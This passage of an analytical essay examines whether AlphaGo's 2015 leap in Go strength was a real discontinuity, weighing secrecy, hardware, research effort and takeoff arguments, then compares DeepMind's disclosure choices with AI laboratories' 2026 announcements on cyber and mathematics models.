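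AI Impacts takes the second view when it subtracts elapsed time. AI Impacts (2019) points out that its method finds no discontinuity if a field makes no progress for a hundred years and then makes a hundred years' worth at once. That is sensible for judging whether a technology has left its long-run path, but less so for judging how surprised people should have been, because by 2015 they had good reason to think the old pace was over. A figure of about five years is a compromise between expecting a full recovery and expecting none.

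The longer history also makes the jump look less strange. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts programs at beginner level by 1987 at the latest and at superhuman level in 2017. There are 38 ranks between 30 kyu and 9 dan, and the professional scale adds two or three stones, so programs gained at most about 1.4 ranks a year on average over those three decades, including AlphaGo's gains. From 2011 to 2015 they were already strong amateurs, better than the great majority of Go players.

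### Is five years a lot?

AlphaGo's jump was not large by AI Impacts' standards. The group calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals more. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of a message. Go is not among the group's 21 case studies. If the previous rate was one rank a year, AlphaGo's jump would be too small to count as moderate, and at the slower rate it would barely qualify.

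The investigation's researchers found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of 38 trends, but they had picked trends they suspected of containing jumps. In an essay drawing on the project's early results, AI Impacts judged advances of that size rare. The investigation's two AI cases contained no such jump: chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, won a major contest. The image-recognition comparison, however, had only two earlier years of data.

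However, measuring a jump in years of earlier progress makes jumps in slow fields look larger. The Eiffel Tower counts as a jump of about 10,000 years because the record height had risen so little since the pyramids. Go programs were improving quickly, so five years of progress meant a large gain in strength. Crazy Stone, rated 1,211 points below AlphaGo, would win about one game in a thousand against it.

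AI Impacts also asks whether a jump is *robust*, meaning that it departs clearly from a well-established trend rather than a weak one. The evidence for AlphaGo is mixed. Grace found that in the Ing prize games of the 1990s, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 within one year, so a gain of four stones in a year had a loose precedent. In another three-year period, the handicap did not change. But the Ing record comes from a few games a year at fixed handicaps. KGS ranks are much better data, and Zen never gained more than two ranks there from one year to the next. A lead of five ranks over every other program is clearly outside that pattern.

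### What secrecy added

Go programs improving by one rank a year would gain 0.3 ranks, about 6% of AlphaGo's lead, in the 110 days between the match and the announcement.

Even this overstates what the delay contributed, because the delay made the jump look slightly smaller. The program DeepMind described in January was the one from October, so the announcement included no later improvements. Meanwhile, the expected strength of public programs had risen for another 110 days. Measured against that trend, AlphaGo was 5.3 years ahead in October and 5.0 years ahead on 27 January.

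The longer silence had a much larger effect. DeepMind published nothing about its program's strength between its paper of December 2014 and the announcement 13 months later. The surviving evidence gives a rough idea of what happened inside the company:

| Date | Evidence | Approximate strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Published results against Pachi | 2 dan on KGS |
| February 2015 | Matthews's account of Hassabis's talk | 3 dan |
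| October 2015 | DeepMind's tournament | 5 ranks above 6 dan |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's later ratings | 8 ranks above 6 dan |

(Matthews was using the British scale. The two scales seem to be close at this level, since a British 4 dan in the KGS thread was also 4 dan on the server.)

If the program improved evenly from December 2014 to the match, it gained about one rank a month and passed 6 dan in late April. If the improvement began in February instead, it passed 6 dan in May. So for about five months before Fan Hui came to London, no outsider had seen what was probably the best Go program in the world, and it was improving roughly twelve times as fast as Zen and Crazy Stone had in their good years.

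If DeepMind had connected each month's version to KGS, outsiders would have watched an unknown program reach 6 dan in the spring and then gain about a rank a month until October. Those five steps would each have been worth about one year of progress, or about two at the slower rate, all well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The program would still have reached the same strength on the same day. By the summer, anyone following it would have concluded that the trend had become much steeper and expected a win over a professional before the end of the year.

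The steep rise in strength was therefore real, but it looked like a sudden step because of secrecy. A measure that counts only jumps made "on one occasion" depends heavily on how often laboratories publish.

The rival program Zen improved quickly once the *Nature* paper was out. It had reached 8 dan by July 2016, and by late August it had its own value network and was running on four graphics chips, according to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016). If DeepMind had described the value network a few months before the match, its rivals might have been a rank or so stronger by January, and AlphaGo's lead that much smaller. A public rating alone would have helped them much less.

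### Adjusting for hardware and data

Some people accept that AlphaGo was far stronger than its rivals but deny that this was an interesting jump, because DeepMind put far more people and computing power into it. Miles Brundage made this case in early 2016, before the Lee Sedol match. He argued that Go had several states of the art at once, each for a different level of effort. Crazy Stone was the best program by one or two people with an ordinary computer. AlphaGo was the best by 15 to 20 leading researchers with a cluster, and nobody had tried that before, so there was no earlier result at that level to compare it with. Brundage still found the achievement impressive, but he thought it was less sudden than it looked and that forecasters should always have allowed for a large new effort.

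Brundage's main evidence was DeepMind's own hardware tests, in which the same networks had ratings from about 2,200 to almost 3,200 depending on the hardware, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and a professional. He inferred that if someone had started the same project ten or twenty years later, with much faster computers, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in a single jump.

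However, much of that range has little to do with the size of the machine. On a single computer, AlphaGo gained 687 points when it ran 40 simulations at a time instead of one, because running one at a time left most of the hardware idle. Moving to the cluster added only another 250 points.

One can also estimate the effect of hardware from what people knew before AlphaGo. Each doubling of computation had been worth about 100 points to earlier programs, and less at the top. The cluster had 1,202 processors and Crazy Stone had 32, which is a little over five doublings, so the extra processors should have added at most 520 points. That leaves about 690 points, or three ranks, for everything else. (The estimate ignores the cluster's graphics chips.)

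Darkforest is the best evidence against adjusting much for the hardware each program played on. It used more than five times as many graphics chips as single-machine AlphaGo, yet was perhaps five ranks weaker.

In computer chess, it was already easy to confuse gains from hardware with gains from programming. In 2008 the Swedish list of chess program ratings moved some programs to a much faster computer, which raised their ratings by 120 points on average. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at about the same time, so the list shows both gains as one big jump. Grace could separate them because other lists had kept their hardware the same and showed a smaller jump. DeepMind's single-machine tests similarly help separate the two causes for AlphaGo, which kept most of its lead in them.

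Brundage's argument is stronger for training. AlphaGo's training took 1,450 chip-days, about 26 times what Tian and Zhu used to train each of their networks, not counting the computing for the 30 million games it played against itself. DeepMind could not have built AlphaGo's value network without that computing power, and the network accounted for about half of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. No earlier Go program had used anything like it, so there was no trend to adjust.

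Brundage also suggested that the collection of human games might explain part of the result. This seems unlikely, because Facebook trained on nearly the same games. The games had been publicly available for years, and others had already used them to train networks.

### A field that few had paid for

In a related argument, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, so its trend showed what a few programmers could achieve in their own time or on small grants. A large new effort should beat such a trend. On this view, AlphaGo is weak evidence about fields where companies already spend as much as they usefully can, because nobody can suddenly multiply the effort there.

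Some arithmetic supports him, because DeepMind was not beating the trend if progress is measured per person-year. If its team grew steadily from two or three people to 15 over the project's 18 months, that comes to about 13 person-years. AlphaGo's lead of 5.3 ranks is then about 0.4 ranks per person-year, while Zen, with one main programmer, had gained about one rank a year.

The comparison is crude. DeepMind began with a weak program and had to catch up, and 13 people working for one year rarely get as far as one person working for 13 years. Both are reasons to think 0.4 understates DeepMind's progress. But DeepMind also started with tree search and much else that people like Coulom had already developed. Still, the unusual event in this account is a company's decision in 2014 to put a team on the problem, and anyone who had known about the team could have forecast faster progress without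 knowing any technical details.

Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that sudden jumps are rare. Its approach to the safety of advanced AI assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. AlphaGo does not contradict that assumption, because its inputs did not grow gradually.

### A few new ideas, a large effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AlphaGo shows how abruptly AI can improve. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that a program with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs does not have 95% of the final ability. In his view, AlphaGo added very little to what researchers already knew, yet it broke the trend. People can list its technical ancestors, but he says these "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing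 ability".

In DeepMind's tests, each of AlphaGo's three main parts was weaker by itself than Crazy Stone, a commercial Go program, but the three combined were rated 961 Elo points above it.

But the tests also show intermediate stages. Versions with any two of the parts were about one to two ranks above Crazy Stone. Programmers outside DeepMind had reached the first such stage by January 2016, when neural networks helped Zen19X gain a rank and Darkforest reach 5 dan. So AlphaGo had precursors, but they were a good deal weaker, and most of the intermediate ones were inside DeepMind.

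Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about whether to measure AlphaGo by its new ideas or by the effort behind it. It added few new ideas to earlier work, but it was by far the largest project in the history of computer Go in people and computing power. If ideas matter more, a laboratory may leap ahead without warning to outsiders whenever it finds the last missing piece. If effort matters more, outsiders can watch budgets and hiring for signs of a coming jump.

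DeepMind supplied both the idea and the effort, so AlphaGo alone can't show which one produced the jump. Other programs offer a little evidence. Facebook had plenty of hardware, but only two people worked on Darkforest, which had no value network and ended up behind Zen. The Zen team got the idea from the *Nature* paper but still teamed up with Dwango, a Japanese company, to get the hardware for training networks. Neither resources nor the published idea seems to have been enough by itself, which is a reason to doubt that either one alone explains the jump.

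### One game and general ability

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might overtake people, would not be troubled by a jump in Go, even one inside DeepMind. According to Issawiki's summary of his view, a Go program is a narrow technology, unlike, say, a city or a country, which has to do well at many tasks.

Suppose that general ability is the average over 100 separate tasks, and that a new method produces five years' worth of progress on one of them overnight. The average moves forward by 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If different tasks jump at different times, the average can rise smoothly even though each task improves in jumps.

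Jumps in individual tasks average out only if they are mostly independent. When one method improves many tasks at once, the average jumps too. Silver and colleagues noted that Monte Carlo tree search, the previous breakthrough in Go, had spread to planning, scheduling and general game-playing. But those are all search problems, and progress in them took years of separate work. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui showed that deep learning and search could master one very hard game. It gave no direct evidence about how many other tasks would follow, or how soon, so Hanson's caution on this point was reasonable.

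### Was there a jump inside DeepMind?

One question on the Issawiki page is whether Go strength jumped within DeepMind. If it did, secrecy cannot explain the jump, because the people doing the work would have seen it too. Another is how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. A long series of discarded designs, each a little better than the one before, would suggest steady progress, while one design that suddenly beat all the others would support Yudkowsky.

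AlphaGo seems to have improved at a surprisingly steady rate after the Fan Hui match. By the ratings that Silver and colleagues published in 2017, it gained 595 points in the five months between the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and 1,119 in the nearly ten months from then until Master appeared online, or about 117 points a month in both periods. Progress before the Fan Hui match was faster, at roughly 190 points a month from the level of Pachi, and some of that came from moving to the cluster. These averages are based on only a few ratings, so they don't show how the pace varied in between, and the versions ran on quite different hardware.

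If there was a jump inside DeepMind, it most likely came from the value network. Adding it to single-machine AlphaGo raised the program's rating by 474 points, or about two ranks. That is two years of progress at the public trend. At DeepMind's own pace it is about two and a half months, so the gain would not have seemed revolutionary to the team even if it had all arrived in one day.

The jump in strength probably did not happen in one day. One value network that DeepMind tried memorised human games. Another learned from games in the style of the imitation network and worked less well in AlphaGo than the final one. These are two of the few unsuccessful designs on record, and the *Nature* paper gives no playing strength for either. If the second was only slightly weaker than the final version, the value network improved in small steps. But if both were useless in play, the final design may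 have produced a real jump.

The paper also omits the total amount of computing used. The largest gap in the published figures is the computing needed to play 30 million games, which can be estimated. The policy network took three milliseconds to choose a move, so at about 250 moves per game, the games would take some 260 chip-days, or less if DeepMind evaluated many positions at once. That brings a single run through the whole training process to perhaps 1,700 chip-days. The number of runs DeepMind made before it had a version worth showing to Fan Hui matters much more, but the paper does not give it. If there were ten, AlphaGo would have required ten times the computing that its published method suggests, and the case for adjusting the jump would be correspondingly stronger.

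DeepMind very likely has the ratings that would answer most of this question. The paper credits four people with building a system for evaluating AlphaGo, and a team that compared dozens of versions in tournaments must have known which was strongest at any time. A dated list of those results, even one figure a month from December 2014 to October 2015, would show whether the program improved steadily past 6 dan or made a sudden jump.

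## The AlphaGo announcement compared with later disclosures by AI laboratories

DeepMind has not published such a list of ratings, although it described AlphaGo's method in enough detail for rivals to copy it. Explaining how a program works and saying how strong the current version is are separate decisions. A laboratory can time or withhold at least four things: the fact that it has a result, the method, the strength of its system, and access to the system itself. DeepMind treated them quite differently:

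| Kind of disclosure | What outsiders got | When |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The 5–0 score against Fan Hui | 27 January 2016, after 110 days |
| Method | Training, networks and search of the October version | The same day |
| Strength | Ratings of the October version, nothing on the current one | The same day |
| Access | Game records, but no program to play against | Never |

Programmers mostly wanted the method, and the Go program Zen had its own value network seven months after the paper came out. Lee Sedol needed to know AlphaGo's current strength, which he could learn only by playing it. Other professionals needed access to a strong program, and their play hardly improved until they could use ones built by other people.

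### Bostrom on openness

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. DeepMind was open about AlphaGo's science but did not release the source code. It was fairly open about its goals, since Hassabis had named 2016 as his target and the company announced its next opponent in advance. It disclosed what AlphaGo could do in October but not what it could do by January. Openness about data hardly mattered, because the human games were already public, and a Go program needs no safety techniques.

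Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. He found the longer term harder to judge, partly because the answer may depend on whether one wants to benefit people alive today or gives equal weight to all future generations. His central concern was racing, because competitors who can easily keep up with each other may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to get to advanced AI first. In *Clopen AI*, a response to the debate from the same summer, Krakovna (2016) also took seriously the opposite fear, that secrecy would leave a few people in control of the technology.

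Publishing AlphaGo's method let rivals catch up faster, and DeepMind led by only about a year at each level of play, which supports one half of the racing argument. The case gives no evidence about whether closer competition makes laboratories careless, because nobody had to skip a safety precaution to build a better Go program.

Bostrom later used the match to make a different point in a set of slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), which puts Lee Sedol's statements in order. Lee first judges AlphaGo on its games against Fan Hui and expects to win "by a near landslide", but ends up speechless. He had the method, the result and the game records, but he didn't know AlphaGo's current strength.

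### Four disclosures from 2026

AI laboratories now make announcements like AlphaGo's every few weeks, and they differ in what they share and with whom. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. IAPS's policy briefing *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies to reduce the risk of misuse. Those companies used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

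The other three cases come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proved that the equations for the flow of fluids can break down in finite time, which settled one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also announced a proof concerning quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together.

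Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's own dates for the first proof, and the Chinese news story *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026) gives those for local smoothing. AlphaGo is in the table for comparison:

| Case | Obtained | Disclosed | Who knew first | Could outsiders test the system? | Method published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | By 9 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | At least 35 named people | No | Yes |
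| Mythos Preview | Before 7 April | 7 April | Anthropic | Selected companies and a UK government institute | Test results only |
| Navier–Stokes | 5 September | 8 September | OpenAI, then two rival researchers | The proof, but not the model | Proof and an outline of the search |
| Local smoothing | 18 October | 26 October | OpenAI and experts it consulted | The proof, but not the model | Proof only |
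| Quantum chromodynamics | Not given | 26 October | OpenAI and a group of physicists | No | No |

The proofs were disclosed after three and eight days, much sooner than AlphaGo's 110, but the public had to wait longer for the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI set the new model to work on 1 September and, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was still working on releasing it on 6 October. The models available to the public were therefore at least five weeks behind what OpenAI had.

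When AlphaGo passed the best public Go programs in the spring of 2015, outsiders had only a second-hand report of a talk to go on. OpenAI, by contrast, has repeatedly announced what an unreleased model could do while still working on it. It did so in May 2026 with one result in geometry, and again a few months later with the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which came from Astra before its release. Early news of a result is very useful to anyone forecasting AI progress, even without access to the model.

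With its proof about quantum chromodynamics, OpenAI did the opposite of what DeepMind had done with AlphaGo, disclosing the result but holding back the argument. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, the physicists who had agreed to study the proof preferred to write it up themselves before anyone released the machine's version. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for each of its October results, and admitted that choosing them "creates asymmetry of information". For one result, a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems, two of the three shepherds had proposed the hypothesis themselves. They were well qualified, but they also got a head start on the rest of their field. The people who knew early about Fan Hui's defeat gained much less of an advantage, since few of them worked on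 rival Go programs.

### Reasons to wait

The best argument for delaying an announcement is that early ones are sometimes wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the website Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions in the existing literature. Hassabis was among the critics, and Weil deleted the post.

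OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when one of its models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Before announcing the result, OpenAI had outside mathematicians, including Bloom, check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper to explain it.

How long checking takes depends on what needs checking. OpenAI took 17 hours to write the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Nature* spent 55 days on the AlphaGo paper, including revisions. Most of that effort presumably went into the method, because the score of a refereed match needed little verification. DeepMind could have announced the result in October and published the method in January, although the journal might well have objected. The need for careful checking therefore justifies the delay in publishing the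 method but does little to justify the delay in announcing the win.

DeepMind's paper was also unusually complete, and a laboratory that publishes faster may explain less. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 covered 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) repeats the release's warning that some of the results not yet in Lean "could have issues".

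Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. That is less than 5% of the total, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. For the mathematicians who received the results, I don't think this was worse than DeepMind's approach.

They could start using most of the proofs immediately, but they had to do some of the checking that referees would otherwise have done.

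Delaying an announcement doesn't guarantee a full explanation. DeepMind published the method behind the October version quickly because it announced that version in a *Nature* paper. It announced Master through the games themselves, so it could publish the paper later.

Another reason for silence is to give both sides time to prepare a proper public test. DeepMind could settle the terms of the Lee Sedol match in private, and Lee got six weeks and five game records to prepare. But he couldn't study AlphaGo's recent games, as he could have studied a human challenger's, so he prepared using games by a much weaker version than the one he played. Releasing a few games by the current version would have made the preparation fairer without delaying anything.

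### What outsiders lose

People who don't know the current state of a system base their plans on old evidence. In Go this did little harm. Some players lost bets, and a few programmers worked on methods that were already out of date. With Mythos Preview, the same mistake affected a debate about security.

After Anthropic's announcement, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests of hacking ability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some of those tests had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The sceptics had made the same error as the professionals who judged AlphaGo in February 2016 by its games from October 2015, but theirs was harder to notice because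 both versions had the same name.

Some tests had also become so easy that they no longer distinguished the two models, and only harder tests showed the gap, much as handicap games had for AlphaGo.

The maker of a system also chooses how to present it. DeepMind stressed the 5–0 score and the thinly supported claim that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early. It could have done the same if it had announced the result the day after the match, but because it kept the win secret, outsiders had no competing account ready when the news came out.

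OpenAI's mathematics results show how much presentation can matter. In September it published a chart on which its internal model solved nearly 48% of a set of selected open problems, about three times Astra's best result, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026). In October it disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all attempts. Both the September and October figures are remarkable, and they differ mostly because the problems were different. But a reader who had seen only the September chart would have greatly overestimated the model's chance of solving a typical open problem. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the number of attempts itself, since DeepMind never said how many designs it had tried before AlphaGo.

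Access to a model would let outsiders choose their own tests. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a critic who thought the model "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate it. That objection was fair in general but weaker in this case, because *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a step up over earlier models, with the largest gains on multi-step simulated attacks. No outsider had tested AlphaGo in this way before it played Lee Sedol.

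### When a rumour is enough

Disclosing only that a result exists seems the most cautious option, and for AlphaGo it would have been. Go programmers already wanted to beat a professional, so they would have learned from the disclosure only that it was possible. They had learned nearly as much from Hassabis's hint in the autumn of 2015, and no rival appears to have built a working value network in the next two months.

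In mathematics, a hint can be much more useful. OpenAI says it began work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that two of the million-dollar problems had been solved. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, who had spent almost a year on closely related work and made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the remaining prize problems and had its proof 88 hours later. Willison asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to make others spend millions of dollars on computing. He compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for others to find it.

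The episode is not a clean test. OpenAI also cites the sudden improvement in its model as a reason for trying, and might have tried soon anyway. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned more than a rumour, since the pair had used its tools for their drafts. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication and that the two proofs differ significantly, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its tools had helped to improve its models.

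The ten results from Astra are better evidence, because other people repeated part of the work with weaker models. In the thezvi post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an observer who reports that two public models, used in an ordinary chat window, had since proved one of the ten, the existence of a kind of infinite group that mathematicians had long looked for. Mowshowitz concludes that people had simply not asked. If so, some of Astra's apparent advance came from OpenAI trying problems that others had not tried with their models, much as DeepMind's lead in Go came partly from being the first to put a large team on the problem.

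This makes early disclosure a greater disadvantage for a laboratory than it was for DeepMind, and it makes long secrecy harder. A company that waits 110 days to announce a famous proof now seriously risks someone else publishing it first, which was hardly a risk for DeepMind in 2015.

### Where Go is a poor guide

Experts argued about how to convert Elo points into Go ranks, but nobody doubted that winning more games meant being better. Hacking ability has no single agreed measure. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% chance that the true lead was between three and 13 months. That trend covers little more than a year, a much shorter record than Go's. Several of the scores also come from the laboratories' own reports, whereas no laboratory controlled the ranks on KGS.

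Even that index mainly measures the ability to exploit a flaw that someone has already found. The ability to find flaws is harder to judge. In April, 21 organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they reported 262% more. Much of that rise could come from people looking harder rather than from better models, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the advance in exploiting flaws was large but the advance in finding them is unclear.

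Miles Brundage started the argument over effort and ability in discussing AlphaGo's hardware, and Zvi Mowshowitz makes it again for Mythos in *Claude Mythos #3*. Mowshowitz considers Mythos no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed, but he adds that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break itself.

Revealing a win at Go was also harmless, because nobody could have hurt anyone with AlphaGo's method or a copy of the program. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview so that companies could repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool, which is a much better reason for restricting access than any DeepMind had. It does not justify hiding that the model exists or roughly how capable it is, because defenders need to know both to prepare. Anthropic disclosed both while keeping access narrow. For a dangerous system, this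 seems better than what DeepMind did with AlphaGo, which was to publish the full method but keep the program's current strength secret.

DeepMind was several ranks ahead of every other Go developer, while today's leading AI companies are closer together. GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, and IAPS notes that Anthropic's previous model, released in February, was already a notable jump. So the public had seen models not much weaker than Mythos Preview before it was announced, whereas the strongest programs between Zen and AlphaGo existed only inside DeepMind. Frequent releases by several companies make a surprise as large as January 2016's less likely, as long as their unreleased models don't pull far ahead of the ones they sell.

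Outsiders can check that condition only if a laboratory gives them access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four independent groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its systems on its premises, under rules that include set periods for publication and disclosure. The groups will evaluate whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work, so they may have little to report about how capable the unreleased models are. A similar arrangement at DeepMind in the summer of 2015 would have needed only one outsider with permission to publish AlphaGo's rating each month.
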